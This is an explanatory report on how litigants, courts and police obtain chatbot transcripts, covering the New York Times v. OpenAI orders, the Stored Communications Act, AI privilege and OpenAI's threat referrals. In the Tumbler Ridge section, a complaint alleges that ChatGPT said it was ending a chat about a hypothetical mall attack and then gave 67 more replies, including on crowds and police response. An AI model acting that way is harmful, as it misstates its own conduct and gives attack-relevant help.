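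Deployers could solve much of the problem with a better trigger for keeping transcripts. Because the storm claimant gives a policy number, the insurer could attach the chat to the claim file immediately and keep both for as long as the customer can sue, without waiting for a complaint about the agent. Similarly, Moffatt applied to Air Canada for his refund six days after the chat, so linking customers' chats to their refund requests could have preserved the conversation well before he sent the screenshot. Agents that handle insurance claims, job applications or credit decisions should have similarly long default retention periods, because the organisation already keeps a file on the same matter.

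The company behind a general chatbot has no claim file and usually can't tell when a reply about medicines has made someone ill. Extending retention whenever its classifiers detect talk of self-harm or a medical emergency would take away users' control over some of their most intimate conversations, even when the classifiers were wrong. Keeping transcripts for a short period after users delete them is easier to defend if the company offers a copy before erasing them permanently and promptly suspends erasure when someone complains. Some people who discover harm late will still have no transcript, but avoiding that would mean keeping millions of conversations that users had chosen to delete.

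## What can opponents in a lawsuit obtain?

In May 2025 a federal court in New York made OpenAI keep conversations that its users had chosen to delete. The users had nothing to do with the case, a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. By March 2026 the same court had also ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other publishers 108 million conversations.

### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers later joined the case. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT can repeat those articles word for word. Users' conversations are evidence for the second claim. The publishers asked for chat logs related to their content during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

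The publishers feared that OpenAI was deleting relevant logs. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused within days. Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, tried to join the case on 16 May to oppose the order, according to Law360's *OpenAI*, but Wang did not let him.

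OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) argues that the publishers were speculating about what they might find, and that the order conflicted with the company's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews Wang's decisions, upheld the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is plausible, since someone who uses a chatbot to get around a paywall has a reason to hide it. But the order also covered chats that people deleted about private matters, such as an illness or a divorce.

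The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most use of the API. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu or to business customers with zero data retention, so large organisations could still delete their chats while ordinary users could not. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. At the publishers' insistence, it kept a limited set of data dating from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

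### The 20 million conversations

The publishers sought only some of OpenAI's logs. In the opinion, Wang put the total at tens of billions, according to National Law Review. OpenAI stores the logs compressed and told the court that it could not search their text without decompressing them first, so the two sides negotiated a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers eventually accepted.

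In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI should hand over. The publishers wanted all of it, while OpenAI wanted to run search terms and produce only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. On 10 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in de-identified form.

In the objection it filed with Stein, OpenAI (2025) relied on the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to match their request, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI wrote that the publishers had conceded that the other 99.99% were irrelevant, which Wang later disputed.

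Wang found that conversations could be relevant even if they did not reproduce the publishers' work, because OpenAI was relying on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Whether it applies depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. To judge whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, the publishers need to know how often people use it for news, and OpenAI may want to show that they rarely do. Searching the conversations for "The New York Times" would miss some of this use, such as a request for a summary of the morning's headlines.

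OpenAI argued that lawyers would receive private material from people with no part in the case, including letters to partners, questions about immigration status and financial plans. It cited a case in which an appeals court objected to the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls without a check for relevance. Wang had pointed to a copyright case against Anthropic, in which a court ordered the company to produce a whole sample of 5 million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily, so the court had not needed to weigh users' privacy.

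Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations. OpenAI had argued that she should have chosen the method least burdensome to users' privacy, but Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that the company cited no case law requiring this.

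National Law Review reports that Stein distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Unlike people whose phones are secretly tapped, ChatGPT users know that OpenAI receives their messages. But few of them would expect a newspaper's lawyers to receive them too.

Wang relied on three safeguards: only a sample of the pool is handed over, identifying details are removed, and a protective order limits how the parties can use the evidence. The sample is at most 0.2% of the pool, so any particular conversation is unlikely to be in it, but sampling does not protect the people whose conversations are included. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary with no sympathy for OpenAI, argues that Wang trusted anonymisation too much. The law firm Anderson Kill says it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed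 identifying details, and what people write can identify them even without a name.

According to Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise logs. The preservation order therefore added nothing to it. For more than four months, users could not delete conversations that the publishers' main sample would not include. The sample also can't show whether Stein was right that people who infringe copyright tend to delete their chats. Ars Technica reports that the publishers later sought deleted chats as well.

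### Another 88 million, and a request for sanctions

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. They are therefore more likely than later logs to contain copied text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". It reports that the parties would discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference, so users could not follow the talks about their own chats.

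Wang put off deciding whether to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. On 9 July the publishers filed a motion for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers rely on an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier claims. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the reporters. There appears to be no public ruling on the motion as of early December 2026.

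If the accusation about search tools is true, it weakens the case that such a large sample was needed. The court might have found the relevant conversations without moving 20 million others if it had known OpenAI could search its archive. The publishers have far more money for lawyers than Jake Moffatt or the storm claimant, but they still had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what it stored and could search.

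### The Stored Communications Act

The publishers could demand logs from OpenAI because they were suing it. In a lawsuit between two other people, a litigant who wanted chats from OpenAI would have to send it a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. A federal law blocks such subpoenas to many online services.

The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service, such as e-mail, lets people send or receive messages. A remote computing service, such as online file storage, offers the public computer storage or processing. One company can provide both.

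The Act bars these services from knowingly disclosing the contents of their users' communications to anyone, apart from listed exceptions. A provider may disclose a message to its recipient, with the consent of the sender or recipient, in some emergencies, or to the authorities when they use the required legal process. Civil subpoenas are not on the list, and courts have generally refused to add them. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court stopped Apple from subpoenaing a news site's e-mail provider for messages that might show who had leaked the company's plans for an unreleased product. A litigant in Apple's position has to request the messages from someone who sent or received them. The ban applies only to content, so a provider can still give a private litigant other records, such as the name on an account or login times.

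Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that it does. She notes that courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries and online form entries as the contents of communications. Prompts are similar, and a chatbot's replies also convey the substance of the exchange. She cites two surveillance law experts, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a prompt qualifies as an electronic communication even if no second person receives it.

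Pfefferkorn also cites a warrant application for ChatGPT data in which a federal agent relied on the Act. She admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for e-mail accounts.

Her argument that prompts are communications is persuasive, but the company that receives them must also be a kind of service the Act covers. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that receiving information from customers through its website did not make Amazon an electronic communication service. A court could treat OpenAI the same way if it sees ChatGPT as the other party to the conversation rather than a carrier of messages between people. The Act's consent exception also allows an intended recipient to agree to disclosure, so if OpenAI is the recipient of every prompt, users have little protection under the Act from the company's own decision to disclose.

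Another problem is that the ban does not apply to content held by a remote computing service if the company may access it for purposes other than storage or processing. OpenAI, for example, uses some chats to train its models. In 2024, after a man charged with murder subpoenaed the victim's messages from Snap and Meta, a California appeals court ruled that the companies fell outside the Act because they could use their customers' messages for their own business. The state's Supreme Court took up the case, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) describes a brief urging the court to restore the protection. If courts follow the appeals court's reasoning, the Act's protection could depend on whether a chatbot is trained on its users' conversations.

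OpenAI's November 2025 objection to the order for 20 million conversations relied on the discovery rules and on users' general right to privacy, and did not cite the Act. A year later, OpenAI relied on the Act in lawsuits over a mass shooting.

### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025 without alerting the police. Survivors, victims' families and the province have sued the company in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs already had her chats, so the dispute was about whether the public could read them, and OpenAI asked the court to keep them sealed.

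On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations. The public normally has access to court records, so OpenAI needed specific and compelling reasons for secrecy, and she found that it had not given any. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports how she answered the company's arguments. OpenAI cited the police investigation, but the police had not asked for sealing. It also made a "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, but in more than a month nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed sealing. The press had also already published many of the messages.

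Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This is narrower than a ruling that the Act doesn't apply. OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, and another company could argue the point more fully. The Act also restricts what providers disclose, which makes it an awkward basis for sealing documents that plaintiffs have filed in court. The ruling therefore doesn't defeat Pfefferkorn's argument, but a provider that relies on it can no longer assume that a judge will agree.

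Corley allowed only narrow redactions. Advice on making explosives and other weapons stays out of the public file for now, and she gave the two sides 14 days to discuss a proposal to file those conversations under seal. Some names also remain hidden for safety reasons (Lee, 2026, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*). Corley rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a minor with mental health problems, and Corley considered the chatbot's responses to her central to the cases.

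The day before the release, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, as it had in the Raine case, and counted more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

On 8 December the court unsealed documents including a 90-page complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. His is one of 41 lawsuits over the shooting. *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT* (McIntyre, 2026) describes an exchange from May 2025 about a hypothetical attack on a shopping mall. ChatGPT refused to discuss it and told the shooter, Van Rootselaar, that it was ending the conversation. When she persisted, it generated 67 more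 replies in the same thread, including some about how crowded the mall was and how police might respond.

OpenAI's total of refusals, like the counts in the Raine case, does not show what came after each refusal. That is a good argument for unsealing the messages themselves. However, Stacey's lawyers selected the chats in his complaint, and no court has yet tested his allegations.

Corley's reasons also limit the reach of her ruling. Van Rootselaar was dead, the press had already quoted many of her messages, and nobody came forward to defend her privacy. A living user who asked a judge to seal chats about an illness or an assault would have a much stronger case.

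### A litigant's own chats

The Stored Communications Act restricts providers, not users. The federal rules require a party to a lawsuit to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". ChatGPT users have control of their chat histories because they can export them.

Suppose the storm claimant had also asked ChatGPT at home whether an insurer could reject a claim after 30 days. The insurer would want that chat, because it could show that the claimant knew the real deadline and did not rely on the agent's promise of 60 days. The insurer could ask the claimant for it, and a judge could punish a refusal. The request has to be proportionate, so the insurer should get the conversations about the claim but not years of unrelated ones.

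The table shows how the route to a transcript depends on who is asking and whose conversation it is.

| What the litigant wants | Whom to ask | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wants the insurer's log of the storm chat | The insurer, as the opponent | The insurer may have deleted it or never made one |
| The customer wants the AI company's copy of that chat | The AI company, by subpoena | The copy may have expired; if the Act applies, the customer can probably consent to disclosure |
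| The insurer wants the customer's private ChatGPT history | The customer, as the opponent | The chats must be relevant, and some may be protected as preparation for the lawsuit |
| Suzanne Adams's estate wants her son's chats | OpenAI, as the opponent, or her son's executor | OpenAI may object that the Act applies; the executor could remove that objection by consenting |

The last row shows how Pfefferkorn's reading could hurt people whom a user has harmed. She argues for it to protect users from government searches, but it would also let OpenAI object when the Adams estate asks for evidence. Under her reading, Judge Kahn's order to produce an alleged stalker's chats would also have been harder to justify. If Congress updates the Act to cover chatbots, it could avoid this by letting a judge order disclosure to someone the user has allegedly harmed.

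### Heppner and Warner

A litigant can withhold some relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that one side prepares for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges considered whether chats with an AI system qualify for protection and reached different results.

In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors charged a former chief executive, Bradley Heppner, with fraud. He had used Claude to prepare about 30 documents on his possible defence, then shared them with his lawyers, who had not told him to use it. Federal agents found the documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them.

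Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' prompts, train on them and disclose them to others, including the authorities. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them. Rakoff suggested that privilege might have applied if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, since the chatbot might then have worked as their agent.

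In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Sohyon Warner represented herself in an employment discrimination suit in Michigan, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused. He held that her work with ChatGPT was protected as work product, meaning preparation for the lawsuit. A litigant loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti wrote that chatbots are "tools, not persons", and held that Warner had not given up the protection by typing her material into one.

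Warner received more protection for her notes than Heppner, who had several lawyers, partly because the judges applied different law. Disclosing a communication to almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection is harder to lose. The civil rule also protects documents that a party prepares personally, which helped Warner because she was representing herself. Rakoff, in Heppner's criminal case, read the work-product doctrine as protecting lawyers' strategy.

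But the judges also disagree about whether typing into a chatbot discloses information to the company that runs it. Rakoff treated Heppner's prompts as disclosures to Anthropic, while Patti treated Warner's as the use of software. Patti's view fits ordinary practice better, because e-mail and document services also reserve rights over what their customers store, and courts don't normally conclude that a letter to a lawyer loses its privilege because the client drafted it online. Rakoff's other reason is harder to answer, because attorney-client privilege protects a relationship with a lawyer and Heppner had consulted a product. Neither ruling binds other courts, so a litigant with a lawyer is safest asking the lawyer before using a chatbot to prepare a case.

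Both protections are also narrow. Warner's covers only preparation for a lawsuit, so it would not cover Adam Raine's conversations about suicide, or the storm claimant's question to ChatGPT if they asked it before they expected a dispute. Lee similarly concludes that privilege in Canada does not cover a question to a chatbot about one's legal situation, because it is not a confidential communication with a lawyer.

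### Sam Altman's "AI privilege"

On 5 June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "AI privilege". He wrote on X that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In a podcast interview the next month, he objected that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce people's most sensitive conversations.

There is a good case for giving these conversations some protection. People ask chatbots questions they would otherwise take to a professional, and those who can't afford one have the most to lose if an opponent can read the answers. People can usually keep what they tell a therapist about their depression out of court, but they can't rely on the same rule when they tell ChatGPT. Those who fear exposure may also leave out details the chatbot needs to give safe advice.

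Altman did not say in his post who would hold the privilege, which largely determines whom it would protect. The privileges he compared it to belong to the client or patient, who can waive them. A lawyer can't use the client's privilege to hide the lawyer's mistakes when the client sues. Under a similar rule, Adam Raine's parents could use his chats against OpenAI, as long as the law let a dead user's family or executor waive the privilege. If OpenAI could invoke the privilege, it could withhold the chats from them.

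Even a privilege that belonged only to users could protect OpenAI. Suzanne Adams's estate could not waive her son's privilege, so it would need his executor's agreement or a legal exception. The newspapers would have more difficulty, because they would need waivers from the users in 20 million conversations that no longer include names. OpenAI could then use its customers' privacy to defeat a claim about its own conduct, even if most of those customers did not object to a newspaper's expert counting how often ChatGPT copied an article.

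Professionals whose conversations are privileged also have duties. Lawyers and doctors need licences, must keep confidences and can face malpractice claims, and in many states therapists must act on a serious threat to an identifiable person. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" in its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. This does not strictly contradict Altman, because privilege concerns evidence, while a duty to warn concerns liability. But legislators would have good reason to deny privilege to a company that rejects a therapist's duties.

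A workable law would let only users invoke the privilege. The privilege would not apply when someone sues the AI company over what its system did, although a judge could still keep intimate messages out of the public file. The law would also need an exception for de-identified samples, or cases like the newspapers' would become nearly impossible. With those limits, the privilege would be strongest when the opponent is a former spouse, an employer or an insurer who wants to search a person's private questions for something to use against them. Users have the most to fear from disclosure in those cases, and the AI company usually has nothing at stake.

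Companies can also protect users without a new law. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data or keep it longer than necessary. OpenAI could not have produced 20 million conversations from 2022 to 2024 if it had deleted them by 2025. But users who wanted to return to those conversations would have lost them, and OpenAI would have had less evidence to produce about its own conduct.

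## When do police get transcripts?

Police can get a person's chats without a lawsuit, either by finding them on the person's phone or computer or by demanding them from the AI company. The company can also report a user to them on its own initiative.

### Searching the user's device

The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* found a dozen court cases over two years whose public records cited chatbot transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from users' own devices. A man in Missouri let an officer search his phone without a warrant, and a defendant's lawyer in Michigan offered his client's devices to show openness. The newspaper relied on public records and local news, so the true number is probably higher.

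American police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, or good reason to think the search will produce evidence of a crime. They don't need a warrant if the owner consents. An unlocked phone often gives access to the owner's whole ChatGPT history, so someone who wants to show an officer one message may expose years of conversations unless they limit their consent.

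A device search gives police both sides of the conversation as the user saw it, but not the company's safety flags or hidden instructions. The AI company isn't involved in the search, so its privacy policy doesn't protect the user.

### Demanding the chats from the company

OpenAI (2026) has a policy on government requests that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain content, meaning what the user typed and what the model replied. A subpoena or court order is enough for other data, such as a name or e-mail address, and investigators can often issue a subpoena without showing a judge probable cause. The request must identify the account unambiguously and state the period it covers. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger.

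OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. To get their transcripts, Irish police need an order authorised by a judge, and police from other countries must normally go through the Irish authorities.

American police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. OpenAI may tell the user about a preservation request but doesn't promise to. Christakis warns that these requests can keep deleted and temporary chats from being erased without the user knowing.

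Anthropic also promises to notify users and to challenge requests that are too broad. It encourages agencies to approach its customer first where possible, so police who wanted the storm chat would ask the insurer. Anthropic's report gives a search warrant as an example of a demand for content but does not state that content always requires one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thinks Anthropic could be more precise about this. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy. Pfefferkorn quotes it as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", though she notes that the FBI did get a warrant when it wanted a suspect's Grok prompts.

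These policies matter because the law is uncertain. The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies can give the police, but courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots. The People-First model bill would require police to get a wiretap warrant.

The table shows the number of requests each company has reported.

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
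|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content have risen elevenfold in eighteen months but remain rare. Pfefferkorn calls the earlier totals "shockingly minuscule" for a company whose weekly users make up more than a tenth of the world's population. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the latest figures, reporting that in the second half of 2025 the company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests.

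The two content requests Anthropic received covered eight accounts, so a count of requests understates the number of people affected. Anthropic reports US national security demands separately, after a one-year delay and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

### Warrants that start from the words

In October 2025 Forbes revealed the first publicly known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A Homeland Security agent in Maine was investigating a man suspected of running child abuse websites. According to Forbes, the suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant covered OpenAI's information about whoever had typed those prompts.

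That warrant concerned one person, but Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from its prompts could probably produce a list of accounts too. In a reverse-prompt warrant, police would ask for everyone who typed certain words, rather than for what a known suspect typed. Police have used similar warrants to ask search engine companies who looked up a phrase (keyword warrants) and to ask Google whose phones were near a crime scene (geofence warrants).

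The number of innocent people a reverse-prompt warrant exposes depends mainly on how unusual the words are. The Sherlock Holmes prompt might match one account. A demand for everyone who typed "how to get abortion pills", which EFF gives as an example of a sensitive prompt, could expose thousands. Prompts tend to be longer and more distinctive than web searches, so a careful warrant could be very narrow. But if a company could search by meaning instead of exact wording, police could ask for everyone who had discussed a subject.

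The Supreme Court ruled on a geofence warrant in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police served the warrant on Google and used the location data to identify Okello Chatrie. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining his data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

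In such cases, the government usually relies on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court had already limited this doctrine in 2018 for phone companies' records covering days or months. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Chatrie* concerned only a few hours of data, held by a technology company. Chatrie had also opted in to Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her opinion that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

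This reasoning should help chatbot users. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a conference, held before the ruling, where speakers argued that chats can reveal even more than location records because people use them to discuss their health, beliefs and relationships. Prosecutors could answer that a phone sends its location automatically, whereas users choose what to type. But people also choose what to write in e-mails, and American courts generally require a warrant for those.

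Even if courts treat reading chats as a search, they could still approve a reverse-prompt warrant. The police would have to show probable cause and describe specifically what they want, and the Supreme Court left open how those requirements apply. A warrant to find who typed one strange sentence known to come from a suspect could meet them, but a warrant for everyone who asked how crowded a shopping mall gets on Saturdays should fail, because nearly all of those people would be shoppers.

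OpenAI requires requests to identify the account unambiguously, which appears to exclude reverse-prompt warrants. But a company's policy can't override a court order, so how much this rule protects users depends on whether OpenAI would fight such a warrant. EFF wants AI companies to commit to fighting them, to warn users in advance and to publish the number of bulk demands they receive. OpenAI's published counts don't list bulk demands separately.

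Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with geofence warrants, which had grown to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. An AI company would find this harder to do, because it needs to search conversations for signs of danger.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

OpenAI's policy lets it disclose a user's data without a warrant if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Police can request an emergency disclosure, or OpenAI can contact them first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff read the flagged material in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate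 an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI's automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Reviewers considered banning the account and referring it to police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president for global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

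Particle News' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to contact the authorities about the suspect's account. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes an allegation, untested in court, that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account.

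Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the police released her name. The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT or alert anyone who could have checked on her.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account if it found it today. In the months before the letter, the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and loosened its criteria for referral, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review would be worth doing whenever a company lowers its threshold, because those accounts are the most likely to belong to people it should have reported. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection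 of returning users. Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, the province's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). The company also disclosed more than 200 police referrals between July and September. It received 146 government requests for content in the first six months of the year, so police may now learn about more conversations from OpenAI's own reports than from warrants.

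Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't disclose which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing these numbers.

### Strasbourg and Espírito Santo

On 3 April 2026 a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg because he had told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill an intelligence agent. He said he had been testing the system's reliability. Particle News' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg* reports that police found no weapon and that prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities hospitalised him against his will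 after his release from custody.

Particle News says FBI investigators detected the exchange, while Ground News reports that OpenAI sent it to the FBI. The second account is more plausible, since the FBI would not normally see a private chat unless OpenAI or the user disclosed it. Either way, the FBI alerted France, and the reports mention no request through the Irish courts. A voluntary referral can therefore bypass the legal checks that would apply if French police asked for the same chat.

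The arrest was an overreaction if the man was only testing ChatGPT. But officers could not know that in advance, and a person in a psychiatric crisis may need help even if he isn't planning an attack. A visit from a local officer and a mental health worker might have been enough.

A Brazilian case shows how hard it can be to tell whether an alarm was false. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Espírito Santo state who had apparently discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI alerted the Brazilian government. Police arrested him on 19 June 2026 because they believed he intended to act by the next day. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, adds that police found a rope tied in a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. He was released without charges after 54 days in custody,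 though the investigation continued. His lawyer maintains that he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's prompts without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, police could misread a prompt. For example, "I would do it tonight" means something different as an answer to "How would your villain act?" than as an answer to "Are you thinking of hurting your son?" Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts stress that it is important to analyse such conversations in their full context.

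### Why most alarms would be false

Very few chatbot users are planning an attack, so even an accurate detection system will mostly flag people who aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning serious violence. Its classifier, the software that scores conversations for danger, catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Human reviewers read every flagged case and refer 90% of the flagged planners to the police, along with 1% of the people flagged by mistake.

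| Stage | People planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| The classifier flags them | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Reviewers refer them to the police | About 89 | About 1,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, because 0.1% of an enormous group is far more people than 99% of a tiny one. Human review improves the odds, but only one referral in 12 concerns a real planner. For half the referrals to be correct, reviewers would have to refer fewer than one in 1,100 of the mistaken flags.

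A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more planners. If it wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 and caught 70% of the planners, reviewers would refer about 63 planners and 100 other people. Roughly four referrals in ten would be correct, but the company would miss 37 planners instead of 11.

The real rates could be much better or worse than these. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter suggest that its reviewers are selective, but nobody outside the company can calculate how often they are right. That would require knowing the number of flags and referrals and what the police found. Christakis notes that companies' criteria and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public.

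The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows it. An unnecessary review by OpenAI's staff invades someone's privacy, but an armed raid can traumatise or kill them. So the calculation is a stronger argument against sending a tactical unit after every referral than against having staff check the flags.

### Should companies have a duty to report threats?

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits depend partly on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, which the company denies. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. The closest model is therapists' duty to act on serious threats, which dates from the California Supreme Court's 1976 ruling in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

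Supporters of a legal duty to report threats can point out that the AI company may be the only organisation that knows about a threat. It also has commercial reasons to stay silent, since customers may leave a service that reports people to the police. The duty would apply to every company, so none could gain users by promising not to report threats.

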